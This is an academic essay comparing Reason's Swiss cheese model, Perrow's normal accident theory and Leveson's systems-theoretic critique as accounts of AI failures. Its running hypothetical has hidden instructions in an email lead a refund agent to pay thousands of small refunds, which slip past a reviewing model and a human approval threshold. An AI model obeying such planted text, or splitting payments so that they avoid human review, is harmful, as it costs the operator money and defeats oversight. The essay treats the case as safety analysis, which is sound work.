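# Systems-theoretic critiques of the latent-condition and normal-accident accounts of AI failures

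## Latent conditions and system accidents: the two accounts and how AI failures are sorted between them

Two of the best-known accounts in safety science of how accidents happen in engineered systems date from the years after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania. James Reason, a psychologist at the University of Manchester, explained large accidents by weaknesses that designers and managers create long before anyone on the spot makes a mistake. Charles Perrow, a sociologist at Yale, argued that in certain technologies some accidents result from the way the parts interact, and that no amount of care will rule them out. Both men wrote about reactors, ships, aircraft and chemical plants, but investigators can also apply their explanations to failures of artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of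 Technology, has criticised both accounts because, she argues, they still explain accidents by failed parts and sequences of events.

In that criticism, an event-chain model explains an accident as a sequence of events, each leading to the next, such as a seal leaking, gas escaping and a flame igniting it. Leveson (2004) held that most accident models are of this type, but acknowledged that they work well for relatively simple systems and for losses caused by physical breakdowns. A component failure occurs when a single part, which may be a valve, a procedure or a person, stops doing what the system's designers intended.

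### Reason: weaknesses that wait

*The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems* (Reason, 1990) draws on five disasters: the Bhopal gas leak in India, the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, the Chernobyl reactor explosion, the capsizing of the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise at Zeebrugge, and the fire at King's Cross underground station in London. Each had several causes, all necessary and none sufficient alone.

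Reason divided the human causes by when and where they arise. An active failure is an unsafe act by someone in direct contact with the system, such as a pilot or a control-room operator, and has an almost immediate effect. A latent condition (which Reason still called a "latent failure" in 1990) is a weakness created earlier and higher up in an organisation, which lies dormant until it combines with a local trigger. The ferry's crew committed an active failure by leaving harbour with the bow doors open. Latent conditions existed before the ship sailed, because the crew was overworked and too small, and management was pressing it to meet a tight docking schedule at Dover.

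Reason took his figures from the nuclear industry. In 1985 the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body, analysed 180 reports of significant events and sorted 387 root causes. Human performance problems accounted for 52%, design deficiencies for 33% and manufacturing deficiencies for 7%, so people were behind at least 92% of the causes. Reason estimated that operators initiated about 8%. One gets this figure by attributing to operators only "failure to follow procedures", which made up 16% of the human performance problems. Counting lack of knowledge or training and miscommunication as well raises the share to about 21%. Most of the causes lie upstream on either count, but the size of that majority depends on who is held responsible for an operator's lack of training.

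In Reason's account, unsafe acts can be traced back to senior executives, who divide money, equipment, people and time between production and safety. Feedback on production is quick and clear, while feedback on safety is sparse and mostly negative, so executives tend to favor production when the two conflict. Line managers then turn these decisions into understaffing, poor training or bad scheduling, which create preconditions for unsafe acts, such as time pressure or ignorance of the system. Any one precondition can lead to many different unsafe acts, most of which nobody could foresee. Reason therefore thought it futile to target particular acts and wanted safety specialists to address the conditions that produce them.

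Between the unsafe act and the harm stand the defences. Defence in depth means placing several safeguards one behind another, so that if one fails the next still stops the accident. The arrangement owes its strength to the independence of the safeguards, and a small calculation with invented figures shows how much. Suppose that four independent defences each fail one time in ten. All four fail together with probability

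0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001, or one time in 10,000.

Now suppose that a shared condition, say a cut in the maintenance budget that leaves every safeguard untested, is present 1% of the time and disables all four while it lasts. The probability becomes

(0.01 × 1) + (0.99 × 0.0001) ≈ 0.0101, or about one time in 100.

The shared condition makes the system a hundred times more dangerous, but an inspector who checked the defences one by one would hardly notice, because each now fails 10.9% of the time instead of 10%. Multiplying those four rates together would give a total failure rate of one in 7,000, when the actual rate is about one in 100. Halving the ordinary failure rate of all four defences leaves the total at about one in 100, whereas halving the time for which the shared condition is present brings it to about one in 200. This arithmetic supports Reason's advice to look for latent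 conditions first.

Real defences do depend on one another. The Challenger's booster rockets had a primary O-ring, a rubber seal, and a second one as backup. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) point out in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that the failure of the primary ring led to the failure of the backup, and that having a backup had persuaded managers that a launch in cold weather was safe. Here one failure led to the other, whereas in the calculation the dependence has a common source, but in both cases multiplying the separate failure rates understates the risk. The sociologist Andrew Hopkins (2023) argues more generally in *Leveson and Dekker on Reason* that major accidents happen because barriers that were supposed to be in place were not, rather than because something extremely improbable occurred.

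Reason illustrates his account with the Swiss cheese model, which he revised from about 1987 until it settled in *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* (1997). The book presents two versions of the model. The elaborated diagram shows a row of failing defences above a triangle containing the organisation, the local workplace and the unsafe acts of front-line staff. Causes pass up through the triangle to the defences. A separate pathway leads from latent conditions straight to the defences without any unsafe act; Hopkins's examples are the two lost space shuttles, Challenger and Columbia, whose crews did nothing wrong. The simplified diagram shows only the slices of cheese, with some holes due to active failures and others to latent conditions, and an accident occurs when the holes line up. This version is more famous, but it leaves out where the holes come from, so a reader who knows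 only the slices could easily miss that Reason's theory is mostly about organisations.

Reason (2000), writing for doctors in the *British Medical Journal*, presented this as a choice between two approaches to error. The person approach blames individuals for forgetfulness, inattention or moral weakness, while the system approach looks at their working conditions and builds defences against their mistakes.

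In 1990, James Reason compared latent conditions to pathogens that live in the body until stress or another outside factor brings on disease. He conceded that the comparison was far from a workable theory and wrote that it would fail if investigators could identify such conditions only in retrospect, for one particular accident. Much of the argument about AI concerns this problem.

### Perrow: accidents that belong to the system

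Perrow's starting point was Three Mile Island. In the encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal*, he counted four failures there. Three had happened before, the fourth was in a newly installed safety device, and the operators could easily have dealt with any one of them alone. Together, the failures produced instrument readings that were correct but misleading. The operators followed their training, which made matters worse, and over half of the core melted.

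Perrow explained such events by two properties of the system. One is interactive complexity, which means that parts can affect each other in unplanned or incomprehensible ways. In a linear system, by contrast, one step leads to the next in an expected and visible order. *Normal Accidents* (Perrow, 1999) illustrates complexity with the tanker Dauntless Colocotronis, which grazed a submerged wreck in the Mississippi and happened to be gashed where an oil tank adjoined the pump room. Oil seeped into the pump room, thinned in the heat, leaked past the packing around a shaft into the engine room, evaporated there and exploded. The crew fought the fire with water, which spread the oil. Nobody had designed a connection between the cargo and the engines, which were merely close together.

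In a tightly coupled system, a disturbance in one part spreads quickly to others, with little slack for recovery. Processes cannot wait, steps must follow a fixed order, only one method leads to the goal, and any buffers or substitutes must be designed in because there is no time to improvise them. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) add in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that a loosely coupled system can absorb failures without losing its stability.

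Complexity and coupling vary separately, and Perrow charted systems on both. A dam is linear but tightly coupled, so when it breaks, everyone understands what is happening but no one can stop it. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since a substitute can stand in for an absent teacher and a dean can retract a bad decision. Nuclear plants are both complex and tightly coupled, and Perrow expected system accidents in systems of this kind. He defined a system accident, or normal accident, as one caused by several failures interacting in a way nobody anticipated. (Leveson uses "system accident" differently, to cover accidents in which no component has failed.) Both properties are matters of degree, and linear interactions predominate even in the most complex systems.

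Perrow called system accidents "normal" because the possibility of them is built into the system, not because they are frequent, as readers often assume. He wrote, "It is normal for us to die, but we only do it once." He regarded system accidents as rare and distinguished them from component-failure accidents, in which one failure leads to others along predictable, linear paths. Component-failure accidents are far more common, and he thought them preventable. His reasons for why they keep happening included pressure for production and investigations that stop at the operator, which closely match Reason's account.

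Perrow also excluded most famous disasters from his category of system accidents. He left out Challenger, Bhopal, Chernobyl and the Exxon Valdez oil spill because designers, managers and workers had made large and avoidable mistakes. Three of those four are among the five disasters on which Reason based his case. Perrow and Reason therefore hardly disagree about the best-known accidents of the 1980s, and their dispute concerns the small number that remain. Hopkins, in *The limits of normal accident theory*, counts this narrow scope as a defect of Perrow's theory. It is a defect only if one wants a general theory of accidents. A rare and unpreventable type of accident deserves its own theory when the technology involved could kill thousands of people at once.

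Perrow concludes that where a system of this type could cause a catastrophe, society should abandon it, scale it back sharply, or redesign it to be more linear and more loosely coupled. Adding safeguards may backfire, because each one is another part that can interact with the rest. Dulac and colleagues recount that in 1966, at the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan, a piece of zirconium installed as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted.

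### The choice as it applies to an AI failure

In *Anatomy of a Disaster*, the sociologist of technology John Downer (2010) argues that Perrow broke with an assumption shared by most students of disaster, including Reason, that accidents give warnings somebody could in principle have recognised. In Perrow's account, the failures that combine in a normal accident are too trivial to stand out beforehand from countless other small irregularities, and they look significant only in hindsight. Sorting an AI failure between the two accounts therefore means asking whether upstream decisions created the weakness or the system's own complexity made the accident unforeseeable.

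A hypothetical case shows how AI failures are sorted between the two accounts. A retailer uses an AI agent, a program built on a language model that can act on its own, to answer complaints and pay refunds. Four safeguards protect the retailer's money: a filter on incoming email, the agent's training to refuse suspicious requests, a second model that reviews every payment, and a clerk who approves large ones. One night an email with hidden instructions gets through, and the agent pays several thousand small refunds before anyone looks.

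An investigator who follows Reason asks whose earlier decisions left the system vulnerable. She learns that the purchasing department bought the agent and the reviewing model from the same supplier, so text that fools one is likely to fool the other. She also learns that a manager had raised the threshold for the clerk's approval to save staff time, and that no one had paid for a test of the filter since the launch. These conditions existed before the email arrived, and an audit could have found them.

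Her colleague, who follows Perrow, looks at how the parts interacted. A translation tool with no safety function had stripped out the formatting that the filter used to recognise hidden text. The finance department had limited the size of single transactions for its own reasons, so the agent split one large refund into many small ones, and small refunds never reached the clerk. Each part had only a minor flaw of a kind that software teams routinely tolerate. Nobody had listed the combination as a risk, and the whole sequence took only minutes.

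Both accounts may have their facts right, and they share some of those facts. A shared supplier is a latent condition in Reason's terms, and Perrow's list of the features of complex systems includes "common-mode connections", which are single sources of failure for several parts. Reason, citing Perrow, expected complex and tightly coupled systems to have more latent conditions. The two accounts disagree mainly about foresight. Reason accepted that nobody can foresee every trigger, but held that an organisation can find its latent conditions in advance if it has access and knows the system. Knowing the system is the harder requirement to meet with a language model, because its developers cannot fully explain why it produces a given output, and Perrow lists "limited understanding" as another feature of complex systems.

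The choice of explanation affects both what the retailer should change and who is responsible. If upstream decisions planted the weakness, the retailer should repair the organisation and keep the agent: buy the reviewing model elsewhere, lower the threshold, and pay for the tests. If complexity was to blame, those repairs block only one of very many paths to an accident, and the next accident will happen another way. The retailer should then give the agent fewer connections, slow its payments until a person can stop them, or take it off refunds altogether. Under Reason's explanation, the managers who made the particular decisions are responsible for the accident. Under Perrow's, they are responsible for running such a system, but not for the accident itself. A company that wants to keep its product therefore has an interest in Reason's explanation.

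Some accidents may fit neither account. Downer's example was Aloha Airlines Flight 243, a Boeing 737 that lost a large section of its fuselage in flight in 1988. It was not a normal accident, because the cause was metal fatigue, a single known process. Downer argued that it was not a failure of foresight either, because decades of tests and experience had given engineers good reason to believe that cracks could not join up as fast as they did. He called this an epistemic accident and thought such accidents more likely in highly innovative technologies. AI seems to be one of these technologies, and an investigator with only the two accounts would have to force an epistemic accident into one of them.

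Leveson proposes asking how control over the system became inadequate, instead of searching for the failed part or the combination of factors that caused the accident. The central question of this inquiry is therefore whether analysing an AI failure in this way makes the choice between a latent-condition accident and a system accident obsolete or only renames it.

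## The argument against Reason: chains of events, and the reply

Leveson argues that chains of events explain accidents badly and that Reason's Swiss cheese model is such a chain. She has much better evidence for the first claim than for the second, and Reason's defenders mostly don't dispute the first. They reply that his model is not a chain of events.

### Where a chain starts and what joins it

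In *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*, Leveson writes that event chains may branch or run in parallel. The events are nearly always component failures, human errors or releases of energy, and the links between events are nearly always direct, which makes feedback hard to represent.

An investigator builds a chain of events backwards from the loss. Every event has earlier events behind it, so nothing in the events determines where she should stop, and the "root cause" is the place where she stopped. *Engineering a Safer World* (Leveson, 2011) gives the usual reasons for stopping: the event is of a familiar kind, it departs from some standard, it is the earliest one that anybody thinks they can put right, going further back may embarrass the organisation, or the information runs out. Jens Rasmussen, a Danish researcher on human error whose work Leveson builds on, thought that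 investigations so often end at an operator because it is difficult to trace causes back "through" a person.

Adding one event to a chain can change the explanation of an accident. In 1994, American fighters shot down two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq. The official report's chain of events includes the helicopter pilots' failure to switch to the radio frequency required in the no-fly zone. According to an independent account, the pilots were obeying orders, because the American commander of the operation had made an exception to that rule to deal with a different safety problem.

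Where people stop tracing the chain of events also determines what they repair. In June 1972 the cargo door of an American Airlines DC-10 opened in flight over Windsor, Ontario, and part of the passenger floor collapsed onto the control cables. The pilot landed safely. Federal investigators and the engineers who had designed the fuselage recommended changes to the aircraft, but the manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, blamed the baggage handler who had closed the door and looked only for a way to stop handlers from forcing it. In March 1974 the cargo door of a Turkish Airlines DC-10 opened near Paris, the floor collapsed again, and 346 people died. McDonnell Douglas again blamed the ground crew, but this time the regulator ordered changes to every DC-10.

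Investigators who agree on the events may still disagree about what joins them. In 1995 an American Airlines Boeing 757 was approaching Cali in Colombia. The pilot asked for clearance to take the Rozo approach, which has its name from a radio beacon, and later typed R into the flight management system, the computer that was navigating. He should have typed all four letters of ROZO. R stood for Romeo, a different beacon near Bogotá, and the aircraft turned towards the mountains and crashed. Nobody disputes either event, but Leveson found seven explanations that connect them:

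- In the rush to descend, the pilot changed course without checking the effect on the flight path.
- The captain entered the beacon without the normal check by the other pilot.
- The approach chart identified Rozo as R, but the computer needed a different identifier for it.
- The computer gave no sign that the first beacon on its list was not the nearest one with that identifier.
- American Airlines had not warned pilots flying to South America about duplicate identifiers, or trained them adequately in how the computer ranked beacons.
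- Jeppesen-Sanderson, the company that supplied the charts and the navigation data, had not told airlines how the two differed.
- No single worldwide standard covered the suppliers of electronic navigation data.

She argues that any one of these is enough in formal logic to complete the sequence, so the choice among them may reveal more about the investigator than about the crash. But the seven explanations are compatible. The lack of a standard helps to explain why chart and computer disagreed, and that disagreement helps to explain why a pilot who saw an R on his chart typed R. Leveson concludes that preventing another such crash requires all seven. Reason's account also accommodates them, with the two lapses in the cockpit as active failures and the other five as latent conditions that existed before takeoff. The Cali example is therefore a good argument against stopping at a single link,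 but Reason had been telling investigators since 1990 to look beyond the cockpit.

Leveson uses Bhopal to show what an event chain leaves out. Her chain has six events. A worker washes out some pipes without inserting a safety disk, water leaks into a tank of methyl isocyanate, the tank explodes, a relief valve opens, the gas escapes, and the wind carries it over the town. The chain leaves out that managers had switched off the refrigeration unit to save money, then raised the temperature alarm's threshold from 11 to 20 °C, and that they had abolished a supervisor's post. It also leaves out an audit two years earlier that had found leaking valves and pipe-cleaning without the disk. Leveson writes that, given the state of the plant, something else would have set off an accident even if the worker had inserted the disk. But Reason had also used Bhopal, one of his own five disasters, to make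 much the same point.

### The charge that the slices are dominoes

The domino model comes from H. W. Heinrich, whose *Industrial Accident Prevention* appeared in 1931. He drew five dominoes in a row: ancestry and social environment, a fault in the person, an unsafe act or mechanical hazard, the accident, and the injury. When the first falls, it brings down the rest. Leveson wrote in her 2011 book that "Reason reinvented the domino model", using slices of cheese for dominoes. *Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee and Le Coze, 2020) quotes a 2011 journal article in which she also objected that Reason's model assumes independent barriers, ends with an operator's unsafe act, and ignores underlying causes other than a lack of barriers.

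Leveson held to this view in *Safety III* (2020), which lists the domino and Swiss cheese models together as linear chains of failure events. The same list includes a model by Erik Hollnagel, a safety researcher who had himself criticised Reason for linear thinking and who is the main target of her paper. Hollnagel had placed Reason's model in an intermediate class that he called epidemiological. Leveson has a separate heading for that class but does not put the Swiss cheese model under it.

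According to Larouzee and Le Coze, the two models look alike but have different origins. Reason and John Wreathall, a nuclear engineer, sketched the first version of Reason's model on a paper napkin in a pub in 1987. Wreathall drew overlapping planes, based on the layered defences of a nuclear plant, and Reason added the holes.

Hopkins wrote the fullest reply. He finds five claims about Reason in Leveson's 2011 book and rejects all of them.

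| Charge against Reason's model | Reply |
|---|---|
| Each failure directly causes the next | When one barrier fails, the next normally holds and stops the sequence |
| An accident has a single or root cause | The elaborated diagram allows for several latent conditions in the organisation |
| Human error gets too much emphasis | Investigators must trace every human error back to the organisation, and latent conditions can also work without one |
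| Systemic factors count for little | Organisational factors are systemic factors |
| Causes from years before go unrecognised | Latent conditions can lie dormant for years |

Most of this follows from a distinction between two meanings of "cause". A sufficient cause inevitably leads to the outcome, provided that nothing else relevant changes. A necessary cause is one without which the outcome would not have happened, which lawyers call a "but-for" cause. With three dominoes and three barriers, and with the arrow standing for "if this, then that", the difference looks like this:

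Dominoes: first falls → second falls → third falls → accident

Barriers: accident → first failed, and second failed, and third failed

An observer who sees the first domino fall can predict the accident, but one who sees the first barrier fail can predict very little, because the second barrier will probably hold. She can conclude that every barrier failed only by reasoning backwards after an accident. Hopkins thinks this backward reasoning is enough for prevention, since an investigator wants to know what would have stopped the accident and does not need to forecast the next one.

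The distinction refutes the domino comparison as Leveson stated it, but it separates Reason's model from Heinrich's less clearly than Hopkins suggests. Heinrich also reasoned from necessary causes. He told safety engineers to concentrate on the unsafe act or the mechanical hazard, because the injury cannot follow if that domino is missing. He admitted that the first domino often fails to topple the others, which Hopkins calls a massive contradiction between Heinrich's theory and his picture. Every domino in a row is necessary as well as sufficient, so the two models differ only over sufficiency. Both lead to the same practical advice, which is to block the sequence of events.

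Leveson's main objection is to that advice. She wrote in 2004 that engineers who think in event chains either remove an event or add "and gates", conditions that must all hold at once, until the sequence becomes very unlikely. Reason's row of cheese slices is an and gate, because an accident requires a hole in every slice. Hopkins is therefore right that Reason's model is not a row of dominoes, and Leveson is right that it belongs to the wider class of event-based models that she described seven years before she made the comparison. She weakened her case by using Heinrich's dominoes to illustrate it.

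Hopkins uses Leveson's own definition of a straw man to accuse her of attacking one. She wrote that definition in a paper criticizing Hollnagel, where she explains that she relied only on Hollnagel's own books because other people's accounts of a theory tend to change it. By that standard, she should have read Reason more closely.

### Which charges survive

The charge that Reason looks for a single root cause fails even against the simplified diagram, where an accident needs several holes. But the question of where to stop looking does apply to him, since he traced unsafe acts back to senior executives and could as well have gone on to the shareholders or the regulator. Reason himself saw the danger of tracing causes too far back. According to Larouzee and Le Coze, he wrote in 1997 that the pendulum might have swung too far towards errors remote in time and place from the accident.

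Hopkins concedes that any accident has infinitely many necessary causes, including that the victim came to work that day, and he keeps only those that somebody can control. This rule is sensible, but it closely resembles one of the stopping rules that Leveson calls arbitrary. Leveson has the same problem, because her generic control structure, the hierarchy of people, organisations and machines that keeps a system safe, ends at the legislature, and whoever draws one for a particular accident must also decide where to end it. She can fairly claim, though, that drawing several levels makes it harder to end the analysis at a baggage handler.

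Reason's text clearly supports Hopkins on human error. Young, Shorrock and colleagues (2004) even made the opposite complaint in *Who moved my (Swiss) cheese?*, objecting that accident investigators had taken from Reason a dogmatic search for latent conditions and risked missing cases where the person at the controls really did make the main mistake. Leveson's journal article contains a narrower version of the original charge, that the model ignores active failures other than an operator's unsafe act. Larouzee and Le Coze answer that she has misread the diagram, whose final event is the accident and not the unsafe act. This answer is weak, because she may well have meant the last event before the accident. A better reply is that from 1993 Reason's diagrams included a path to disaster with no unsafe act in it. Part of her objection still stands, because Reason defined active failures as things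 that people do. A machine that takes a harmful action at the critical moment, such as the agent that paid out the retailer's refunds, fits that category badly.

Hopkins's answers about systemic factors and causes laid years before are correct about Reason, but they partly miss Leveson's point. The passage in her book that makes these two charges, with Bhopal as the example, is about event chains in general and does not name Reason. It applies to him only because she classes his model as a chain. Her next argument is a better objection to him. She writes that several authors have added layers of management and organisation above a chain of events without changing the chain itself. She finds this even in the most sophisticated attempt, by Rasmussen and his colleague Inge Svedung, who still assumed a root cause and a causal sequence. She does not apply the argument to Reason's elaborated diagram,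 but she could have, since it also joins an organisation to a row of failing defences.

Her charge that Reason's model assumes independent barriers is the one that applies most clearly to the simplified diagram and least to the text. The diagram's separate slices with randomly placed holes do suggest independent failures, but the latent conditions Reason describes can weaken several defences at once.

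Criticism of the simplified diagram still matters because many of its users misunderstand it. Larouzee and Le Coze describe Thomas Perneger's survey, published in 2005, of health professionals who used the model regularly and felt at ease with it. He showed them the picture without any text. Most recognised a slice as a barrier and a hole as a failure. Only about half understood that the arrow led to the risk of an accident, 30% identified an active error as one of the holes, and few realised that a hole could stand for either an unsafe act or a latent condition.

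### When every defence works as specified

The hardest case for Reason's model is an accident in which every defence did what its designers had specified. Hopkins's necessary causes are failures of barriers, and he says that any one barrier, working as intended, would have prevented the accident. Whether that is true depends on what "as intended" means. For Leveson, a part fails only if it does not meet its stated requirements, however unwise those were. In that sense Hopkins's claim is false for some accidents, including a chemical release from an English reactor whose control computer had followed its instructions exactly. If "as intended" means "so as to prevent harm", the claim is true of every accident, but only because an event whose harm was prevented would not be called an accident.

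The retailer's refund agent can serve as a test if we suppose that every part of the system met its specification. The filter blocks emails with hidden formatting, and this email had none. The agent refuses requests on a list of suspicious types, and small refunds are not on the list. The reviewing model checks each payment against the limit for a single transaction, and every payment was below it. The clerk approves large payments, and none reached her. The retailer still lost the money, but an investigator looking for holes in the four slices would find none. The retailer needed a limit on the agent's total payouts in one night, and nobody had thought to set one.

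Reason's text can cover this case, because a missing limit is as much a latent condition as an untested filter. Reason even replaced the term "latent failure" with "latent condition". Wreathall told Larouzee and Le Coze that he had advised the change because a decision can leave a weakness behind without being an error itself. Hopkins defends the model as an account of barriers that were missing or did not work, which is narrower than Reason's own vocabulary permits.

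The Swiss cheese picture is worse at showing the missing limit, which would be an absent slice, because people who use the picture look for holes. In Perneger's survey, most respondents thought that mending a hole would make the system safer, but few chose the answer "add a barrier".

Stretching "latent condition" to cover a limit that nobody thought of also creates a problem. If the term covers anything whose absence would have prevented the accident, the model fits every accident after the fact. Reason more or less accepted this. In a 2006 note for Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, quoted by Larouzee and Le Coze, he wrote that standard scientific methods could not refute the model, that no crucial experiment could reject it, and that he had never meant it to be scientific on that level. Two years later he added that in his field the truth is mostly unknowable and matters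 less than practical utility.

Practical utility is a fair standard, but the model has trouble meeting it in the refund case. An auditor who visited the retailer the day before would have checked the four safeguards against their specifications and passed them all. Reason himself had said in 1990 that his approach would fail if investigators could find latent conditions only in hindsight. Leveson's analyst instead asks which limits on the system's behaviour must hold for it to be safe, which Leveson calls safety constraints, and who or what enforces each one. She could write down the limit "The agent must not pay out more than the retailer can afford to lose before a person looks" in advance, without knowing how anybody would break it. Of all Leveson's objections to Reason, this one has held up best. It is also a modest one, since Reason's theory allows an auditor to ask the same question,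 though it gives her no particular reason to do so.

### "Very similar to Reason's"

Hopkins rejects the criticism of Reason but finds nothing wrong with Leveson's approach, which he calls "very similar to Reason's". If he is right, her control structures restate Reason's theory in new terms, and an investigator of an AI failure gains nothing by learning them.

He makes this remark in one sentence and does not argue for it further. Larouzee and Le Coze supply better evidence. In 1995 Reason published a version of his model, drawn vertically, in which an accident is a "loss of control over the risks causing damage". Double-headed arrows represented feedback between the organisation, the workplace and the defences. This was nine years before Leveson published her own model of accidents as inadequate control. Reason soon dropped the diagram, and Larouzee and Le Coze know of no later work that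 draws on it. He had therefore already used the idea of control when he went on to publish the Swiss cheese version of his model.

Both authors also look beyond the operator for the causes of accidents, to the decisions of managers under pressure to cut costs. For an accident like Bhopal, it is hard to see what an analyst could find with one theory that she would have to miss with the other.

Hopkins overstates the resemblance, however, when he describes Leveson's approach as explaining accidents "as a failure of controls". Her point about the English reactor was that the controls had not failed. He also uses "control" to mean a barrier between a danger and the people it could hurt. For Leveson, control is a continuing activity in which someone or something acts on a process, learns from feedback what the process is doing, and acts again. It can fail because feedback is late or misleading,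 even when every safeguard is in place. The Cali pilots had a working computer and a correct chart, but they did not understand how the computer labelled its beacons. Reason can call that a latent condition in their training or in the design. Leveson can add, more specifically, that the pilots' picture of the system no longer matched its actual state and that the display did not correct it, so a designer can see what to change.

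## The argument against Perrow: component failure, and the reply

Leveson's view is closer to Perrow's than to Reason's. Like Perrow, she traces accidents to the way parts interact, and she considers his work on complexity and coupling a substantial contribution. But she objects that he still assumed the interacting things must be failures. She argued this most fully in 2009, with Nicolas Dulac, Karen Marais and John Carroll. They object to Perrow's definitions, his distinction between two kinds of accident, his chart of industries, and the pessimism he derives from the limits of backup systems.

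### Does something have to fail?

Perrow defined an accident as a failure in a subsystem, or in the system as a whole, that damages more than one unit and disrupts the system's output. An incident is a failure whose damage stays within one part or unit. Both definitions require a failure, so an event in which nothing failed is neither an accident nor an incident. Leveson and colleagues add that the definitions count damage to the system but not harm to people, so an event that killed hundreds but left the equipment intact would not be an accident.

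The omission matters for AI because a harmful AI system may go on working normally. The retailer's refund agent paid out money all night without any interruption to its output, so by Perrow's definition the retailer had no accident. Perrow could fix that by adding lost lives and lost money to the definition. The assumption that something must fail is harder to fix, and the argument against it depends on the difference between reliability and safety.

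Engineers define reliability as the probability that a component will meet its specified requirements over time and under given conditions. Safety is freedom from unacceptable losses. An engineer can measure the reliability of a single valve, but she cannot judge whether it is safe without knowing what plant it belongs to. A system can have one property without the other. An unbuilt chemical plant is safe but produces nothing, and a working plant can produce chemicals on schedule for years while poisoning its neighbours. Reactors of the Chernobyl design had a calculated mean time between failures of 10,000 years. Sometimes the two properties conflict. An aircraft carrier would have fewer accidents if only its best pilots landed, and only in perfect weather, but then it could not train the others for combat.

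The main example is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in December 1999. The craft was supposed to descend on its engines, unfold its legs and shut the engines down on touching the ground. Unfolding the legs produced a false signal in the touchdown sensor, which was expected and did not mean the legs were faulty. But the software engineers had instructions to treat that signal as a landing, so their program shut the engines down in mid-air. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Panel Faults NASA’s Mars Missions*, this happened about 130 feet up, and the craft would have hit the surface at about 50 miles per hour. The legs, the program and the engines all worked as specified. NASA could have lost the craft in the same way even with more reliable legs or a second computer running the same program.

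The Mars lander example is a little less clear-cut than Leveson and colleagues suggest. *Testimony of Thomas Young, Chairman of the Mars Program Independent Assessment Team* gives the early engine shutdown only as the most probable cause. The craft sent no telemetry during its descent, so investigators inferred the cause from tests and could not rule out others, such as the parachute settling over the lander. Some accounts also found a fault in the software. Route Fifty's *Line of missing code doomed Mars spacecraft* (2000) reported that missing code and inadequate software testing contributed to the loss. To call code "missing" is to compare the program with what the mission needed, whereas Leveson compares it with what the programmers were told to write. Reason would probably have started with the assessment team's estimate that the failed missions were underfunded by about 30%.

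Perrow has an answer to the charge that he overlooks such cases. In *Normal Accidents* he lists six kinds of component that can fail: design, equipment, procedures, operators, supplies and materials, and environment. Since design is on the list, he can say that the lander's design failed. Leveson had already attacked this way of speaking in 2004. She wrote that software is the design of a machine without the physical machine, and asked what it could mean for an abstraction to fail. She also complained that some fault trees, the diagrams engineers use to trace an accident back to its possible causes, contain a box labelled "Software Fails".

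She has the stronger argument. If a design "fails" whenever the result is bad, every accident includes a failure by definition, and the word no longer helps an engineer decide where to look. "Latent condition" became less useful in the same way when it was extended to cover a limit that nobody had thought of. Even if the lander's design counts as a failure, it was the only one, and a system accident in Perrow's sense needs several. The loss was not a component-failure accident either, because those follow paths that somebody anticipated. It therefore fits neither of Perrow's categories, although the connection between the legs and the engines is exactly the kind of unplanned interaction he wrote about.

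### One term with two meanings

In 2004 Leveson described accidents that arise from interactions among components rather than from the failure of individual ones, and credited Perrow with coining "system accident" for them. Perrow did coin the term, but he meant accidents in which several failures interact. Leveson then proposed "component failure accident" for accidents that arise from failures, including multiple and cascading failures. Taken literally, her definition means that Three Mile Island, which involved four failures, is not a system accident, even though Perrow based the category on it. Leveson and colleagues gave his definition correctly in 2009.

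The two senses sort AI failures differently, as some invented cases show.

| Case | Perrow's sense | Leveson's sense (2004) |
|---|---|---|
| A hospital's triage model receives blank test results from a broken data feed. A backup server is running an outdated version of the model, and the alarm goes to the mailbox of someone who has left. | Yes: three small failures combine | No: several components failed |
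| A shop's agent orders more whenever a supplier's stock runs low. The supplier's agent holds stock back whenever orders rise. Overnight the shop buys a year's supply. | No: both agents followed their instructions | Yes |
| The retailer's refund agent and its four safeguards all meet their specifications, but nobody has set a limit on total payouts. | No: at most one failure, in the design | Yes |
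| A program that screens posts for a website crashes, and abusive posts appear unscreened. | No: one failure with an obvious result | No |

One can read Leveson more generously. Dulac and colleagues write that accidents can *also* result from parts that have not failed, which suggests a broad category that includes Perrow's. The hospital's accident would then count under both senses, but the shop's and the retailer's would still count only under Leveson's.

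The two meanings of "system accident" could mislead readers of an incident report. Perrow argued that system accidents are rare but inevitable in certain systems. Leveson thought that most accidents involving software were system accidents in her sense, and that engineers could prevent them by removing the dangerous interactions. A company that calls its agent's mistake a "system accident" because no part broke, and then adds that system accidents are unavoidable, is using Leveson's definition to justify the label and Perrow's conclusion to excuse the mistake.

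### Failure without a specification

Saying that a part failed, or that it did not, presupposes a specification of what the part should do. Leveson wrote about software that usually behaved exactly as its engineers had intended. A language model's developers train it on very large numbers of examples, but nobody intends its particular answers, and no document lists the right output for every possible input. An investigator therefore has trouble saying whether a component failed when the refund agent obeys an email that it should have ignored.

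She could count every harmful output as a failure, but then a reliable model is just one that does no harm, and reliability is no longer distinct from safety. She could instead count only departures from written requirements, which for a learned model are often statistical. Suppose the retailer requires the agent to judge 99% of emails correctly, and 20,000 emails arrive in a week. The requirement allows 200 misjudgements, and the disastrous email may be one of them. In that case the agent has met its specification while causing the loss, and almost any accident it causes will be a system accident in Leveson's sense. A verbal instruction such as "refuse suspicious requests" does little to help, because it doesn't specify which requests are suspicious.

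Two investigators could thus agree on every fact about an AI accident and still disagree about whether anything failed. This is a problem for Perrow, who has to count failures to recognise a system accident, and for Leveson when she uses "no component failed" as a test. Her case is stronger when she instead asks whether the system as a whole stayed within a safe limit, because the retailer can state a limit on losses without knowing how each email should be answered.

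### What could anyone have anticipated?

In a note, Leveson and colleagues also object that, by Perrow's definitions, a system accident differs from a component-failure accident only in whether anybody could have anticipated the sequence. If so, the label depends on what people knew as well as on what happened, and a better analysis beforehand would turn a system accident into a preventable one.

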